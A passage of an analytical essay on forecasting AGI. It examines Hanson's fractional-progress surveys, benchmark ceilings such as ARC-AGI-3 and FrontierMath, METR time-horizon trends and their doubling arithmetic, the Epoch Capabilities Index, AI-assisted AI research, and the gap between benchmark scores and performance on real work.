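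A few direct forecasts of AGI can soon be checked. Anthropic has said that it expects "powerful AI", which would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes this prediction more precise and gives it about a 6 per cent chance. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance, and only five AI experts, as a group, gave it 9 per cent.

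If Bostrom does affirm it, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did (99 per cent against 91 per cent). About 26 unrelated questions like this one would all have to end without the event to favour the superforecasters as strongly as a single event would favour the experts, and nobody has that many unrelated questions about the arrival of AGI.

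## Measuring progress when the end point is unknown

Researchers can measure what AI systems do today, and how fast that is changing, without knowing how far away AGI is. To turn such a measurement into a date for AGI, a forecaster also has to estimate how much of the measured quantity AGI requires. Some forecasters state that number, but others leave it implicit in a percentage or the top score of a test, where readers easily miss it.

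### What share of the way have we come?

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson asked how far AI had come in twenty years, compared with how far it still had to go to reach human abilities. Hanson, an economist who had been an AI researcher until 1993, had just returned from an AI conference. The most impressive demonstration there was a program that described short videos in words. Human judges rated 26.7 per cent of its sentences as true.

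Hanson guessed that the areas he knew best had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance in those twenty years, without noticeable acceleration, and a few other veterans roughly agreed. If twenty years cover 5 per cent, the whole distance takes 20/0.05, or 400 years, and at 10 per cent it takes 200. Hanson concluded that, "at current rates of progress", human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries.

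Hanson kept asking specialists over the next five years. Wendy Hall said that computer-assisted training had moved less than 1 per cent of the way to human ability in her twenty years in the field, and Claire Cardie estimated 20 per cent for natural language processing. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems, such as timetabling, had already passed human ability twenty years earlier. Hanson wanted them to judge each field as it was understood at the start of the period, so that nobody could redefine it to fit whatever had since succeeded.

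A percentage still needs a known end point, so the walker without a map can't say that she has covered 10 per cent of the way to the town. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that we have no good sense of how much research human-level AI needs, which his experts had to guess. The end point can also move, as it did with driverless cars. Second Thoughts gives the example of cancer, which researchers came to see as many diseases rather than one, so a percentage that an oncologist gave in the 1970s would have been a share of a much smaller problem.

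The calculation also assumes a constant rate of progress. AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question in 2016, and its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extended each answer in a straight line.

| Who answered | Responses | Median wait implied, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | About 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 years |
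| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |

Acceleration could produce this pattern even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose a field covers 5 per cent of the distance in fifteen years and another 15 per cent in the next five. A researcher who has been there throughout has seen 20 per cent covered in twenty years, so she expects to wait another 80. A colleague who arrived five years ago has seen 15 per cent covered in that time, so at the same rate he expects to wait about 27. In the 2016 survey, 67 per cent of respondents said that progress was accelerating. But newcomers may also overrate the progress they have seen.

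A constant speed of progress is hard even to define over several centuries. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty years. Another 372 years at that pace would multiply it by 2^186, or about 10^56, which is physically absurd. Either computing power stops growing long before then, and the speed of progress changes, or progress never depended much on computing power. This is a good reason to reject straight-line extrapolation, but it doesn't show that AGI is near.

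Some of these estimates have held up better than others. In 2012 Melanie Mitchell put progress in her field, analogical reasoning, at 5 per cent in twenty years. Within about a decade, an OpenAI model got nine out of ten right in an informal trial of the letter puzzles she had used in her research. In 2016 Henry Kautz put progress in language at 10 per cent. At that rate the figure would be about 15 per cent by now, which is hard to reconcile with systems that translate, write essays and pass for human in conversation. But no comparable advance has overturned Aaron Dollar's 2014 estimate of less than 1 per cent for robots that grasp and handle objects.

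### Tests and their ceilings

A fixed test has a known end point, because its makers have set a top score. ARC Prize's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system in small interactive worlds where it has to work out the rules. People can solve all of these worlds. ARC Prize has published scores for the test.

| Date in 2026 | System | Score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March (launch) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Best score at launch |
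| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Verified by ARC Prize |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard, the same for every company |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | With OpenAI's features for managing the model's context |

The two September scores come from the same model on the same day, so the 37-point difference is due to the software around the model. ARC Prize compares companies using the standard set-up, on which the best score rose by about 62 points in a little over five months. If the score kept rising at that rate, it would reach 100 per cent around the end of the year. That projection gives a date for finishing ARC-AGI-3, not for reaching AGI.

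Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose even further. When the set launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Epoch AI's corrected set of 43, and it later solved the last problem that no AI system had yet solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer separated better systems from worse ones.

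The problem set changed, which makes the comparison less exact but can't explain the rise. Errors affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Even if they had made the same share of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5 per cent would have meant solving only about 9 per cent of the rest.

A system with a near-perfect score has nearly reached the ceiling of that test, which may be far below AGI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the first test in ARC Prize's series, but 0.37 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when that test came out, so the first score did not mean that only 2 per cent of the work remained. Progress over the next six months would also have surprised anyone who took the 0.37 per cent to mean that machines were decades from solving ARC-AGI-3.

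Even below a test's ceiling, equal gains in score need not be equal gains in ability. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) compares test scores with temperature. One degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but no measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same increase in ability. We can therefore use scores to rank systems fairly well, but can learn little from them about whether progress is speeding up.

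### METR's time horizon

METR uses the time a task takes a human as its unit, which people can understand outside any one test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.) An AI system tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that this curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which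 the curve gives the system a 50 per cent chance of success.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b says how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in the spring of 2026. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80 per cent horizon as 4 hours. A curve with h = 16 and b = 1 fits both figures. It would give the model a 95 per cent chance on tasks of about 50 minutes and a 99 per cent chance only on tasks of about 10 minutes. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because it would need many more short tasks to measure them, so that last figure is only an illustration.

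A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI systems are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. A system with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third.

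In January 2026, METR (2026) remeasured 14 models on a larger set of tasks. These are some of the results, with METR's uncertainty ranges.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculation, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to a fifth. The new tasks had changed the estimates more, raising GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

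Human time is a better unit than a percentage, but it is still uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in time horizons between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from crossing this easier range. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises more evenly with each doubling, so doublings are a more reasonable unit for recent models.

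METR's tasks have a ceiling too. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the rest. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are very few failures to show at what task length its success rate drops to 50 per cent. METR therefore warned in May that measurements with those tasks are unreliable above 16 hours.

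It has since added much longer ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

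### From a trend to a date

A forecaster who trusts the trend can calculate when a model will reach a horizon of H hours. Getting from 16 hours to H hours takes log₂(H/16) doublings, and multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the wait. H is about 167 for a work-month and about 2,000 for a work-year.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait if it doubles every 4 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
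|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 34 months | 60 months |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | 49 months | 86 months |

Counting from March 2026, the horizon would reach a work-year in July 2028 at the faster rate and in April 2030 at the slower one. The November update gives a similar date of about May 2028, starting from a 40-hour week in September 2026 and allowing 5.6 doublings at 3.6 months each.

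The starting value is another source of error. The range for Claude Opus 4.5, from 170 to 729 minutes, spans about two doublings, or eight months if each doubling takes four. The required success rate adds further error, since raising it from 50 to 80 per cent would have lowered Mythos Preview's figure by two doublings.

To use any of these dates as a forecast for AGI, someone has to decide which row of the table AGI belongs to. In an update published in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, cut the horizon his forecast required from three years to one. A threefold cut removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months at the faster rate and eleven at the slower, without any change in what AI systems can do. He may have had good reasons, but he can't determine from METR's measurements alone whether one year is right, so the remaining distance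 is still an estimate, now expressed as a time horizon.

Exponential growth makes this uncertainty look smaller than it is. At the faster rate in the table, horizons of a work-month and an entire career are only three years apart. But this comparison assumes that reaching some horizon on METR's kind of task is enough for AGI. If AGI also needs abilities these tasks don't test, we can't estimate its arrival from the table.

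The growth could also slow down. METR prefers an exponential curve because it fits the data better than a straight line and because nothing yet suggests a slowdown. It notes that a curve that will later level off looks exponential at first, and that small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of where it levels off. Seven more doublings at a constant rate are therefore an assumption, even though the past doublings are well documented.

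### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index to avoid the ceiling of any single one. The index jointly estimates how capable each model is and how hard each test is, so it can use new, harder tests to keep measuring progress when old ones saturate. It put GPT-4 at 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026.

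*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, compares two estimates of the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version is 16.4 points a year since August 2025. According to Naam, about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. At that ratio, the horizon would double every 4.3 months on Epoch AI's estimate and every 3.7 months on OpenAI's.

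The agreement with METR is reassuring, but the two measures are not independent, because the rule of five points comes from models that METR had tested. Both also rely mostly on tasks that a computer can mark. The index has no score that represents AGI. Epoch AI could add 1,000 to every score without losing information, so a reader cannot judge how close a model with a score of 167 is to AGI without knowing what AGI would score.

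### AI systems that do AI research

The dates in the table depend on the trend continuing at its present speed. The trend could speed up if AI systems take over part of AI research, so some forecasters now track how much of that research AI does.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often its coding agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied greatly by type of work, with a rate of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind its latest models, as the Russian report notes.

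METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate, which METR considered very uncertain, that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from the use of AI.

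Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also thought Anthropic's earlier pace might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Naam adds that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for part of the period, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the gain. Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated their answers as very weak evidence. Writing code twelve times as fast may also not speed up research by as much, because experiments may still take as long as before.

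Even if the whole acceleration is real, a forecaster should be careful not to count it twice. A doubling time of four months comes from recent models, so it already reflects some of the help AI gave the people who built them.

### What happens on real work

Naam argues that charts based on tests badly misrepresent what AI can do in practice. He estimates from the companies' own data that AI systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The index would predict horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

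A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the horizon on real work doubles every four months, it will reach any given length about 20 months after the horizon on METR's tasks does. A delay that long would hardly matter to someone who thinks AGI is decades away. Naam's claim about speed matters more. He finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, and if that continues, the gap will keep widening.

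OpenAI's success rates suggest that the answer depends on the reliability required. If tasks in its two groups typically take three and six hours, a curve like METR's drawn through each pair of rates gives a 50 per cent horizon that rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2.4 hours in October, doubling every five months. But the 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. These figures are rough, especially at 80 per cent, because the curve has to extend far below the task lengths in the data. The difference between the two horizons would explain how OpenAI can report rapid progress while Naam sees little. Agents now succeed much more often at long tasks, but they are hardly more useful to a researcher who can't check their work.

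The comparison with METR's tasks could mislead in either direction. METR times people who are new to a task, and someone who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast, so a task that METR rates at an hour may take them only a few minutes. Part of Naam's gap therefore comes from how human time is measured. OpenAI also warned that its staff may give agents different tasks as models improve. The success rate will understate progress if staff hand over harder work each month, and could overstate it if they learn which jobs to keep for themselves.

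### Abilities that nobody measures

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says engineers and businesspeople post METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR denies that an eight-hour horizon would mean this. Its tasks need little background knowledge and have a clear measure of success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score.

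*AI is Racing Forward*, an essay from late 2024, argues that people test AI on passing the bar exam rather than on practising law because the exam is self-contained and has right answers, and that such tasks are also the easiest to train a system on. It lists tasks that get left out because people don't think of giving them to an AI system, such as managing a class of eight-year-olds, reminiscing with an old friend or writing a tightly plotted novel.

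One reader of the essay objected that several of its examples were unfair. For example, an AI system can't reminisce with an old friend, but it might be able to if someone gave it years of their messages. This is a good objection when a system lacks only access, but a weaker one for writing a novel, which a system can attempt without any special access.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but the horizons were very different. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the horizon for software is 40 hours and the horizon for another necessary ability is a thousand times shorter, or 2.4 minutes. If both double every four months, software reaches a work-year in just under two years and the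 other ability in just over five. If the other ability doubles only once a year, it takes more than fifteen years.

In its November update, METR began to measure work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are few, and a single measurement can't show how fast a system is improving. But companies train their models largely on problems with answers that a computer can check, which is a reason to expect slower progress on work that a computer can't check.

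### What makes evidence of progress informative

However impressive a result is, it isn't evidence about the date of AGI if its likelihood ratio is 1, meaning that it is equally likely under the forecasts being compared. Someone who thinks AGI is five years away and someone who thinks it is forty years away may both predict that the software horizon will double again by spring. If it does, neither has a reason to change their estimate. They are more likely to disagree about whether METR's staff will find half of the AI-designed tests useful by the end of 2028, so either outcome would be evidence about whose forecast is better.

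Forecasters should write down in advance what threshold they think AGI requires and why, as they should with a list of missing abilities. A forecaster who says a one-year horizon is enough should also say what she would conclude if a model reached it and still couldn't run a research project.

Researchers need to give old and new systems the same tasks and set-up, time people on the long tasks, and keep enough hard tasks that the best system still fails often. When a company measures its own research, outsiders need to see how the mix of tasks changed and how much more the company spent, because a company can get better results for a while just by buying more computing power.

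The choice of abilities to measure also matters, because AGI can't arrive before the slowest ability it needs. If programming is already far ahead of the other abilities, a first useful test designed by an AI system would be better evidence about the date than another programming record.
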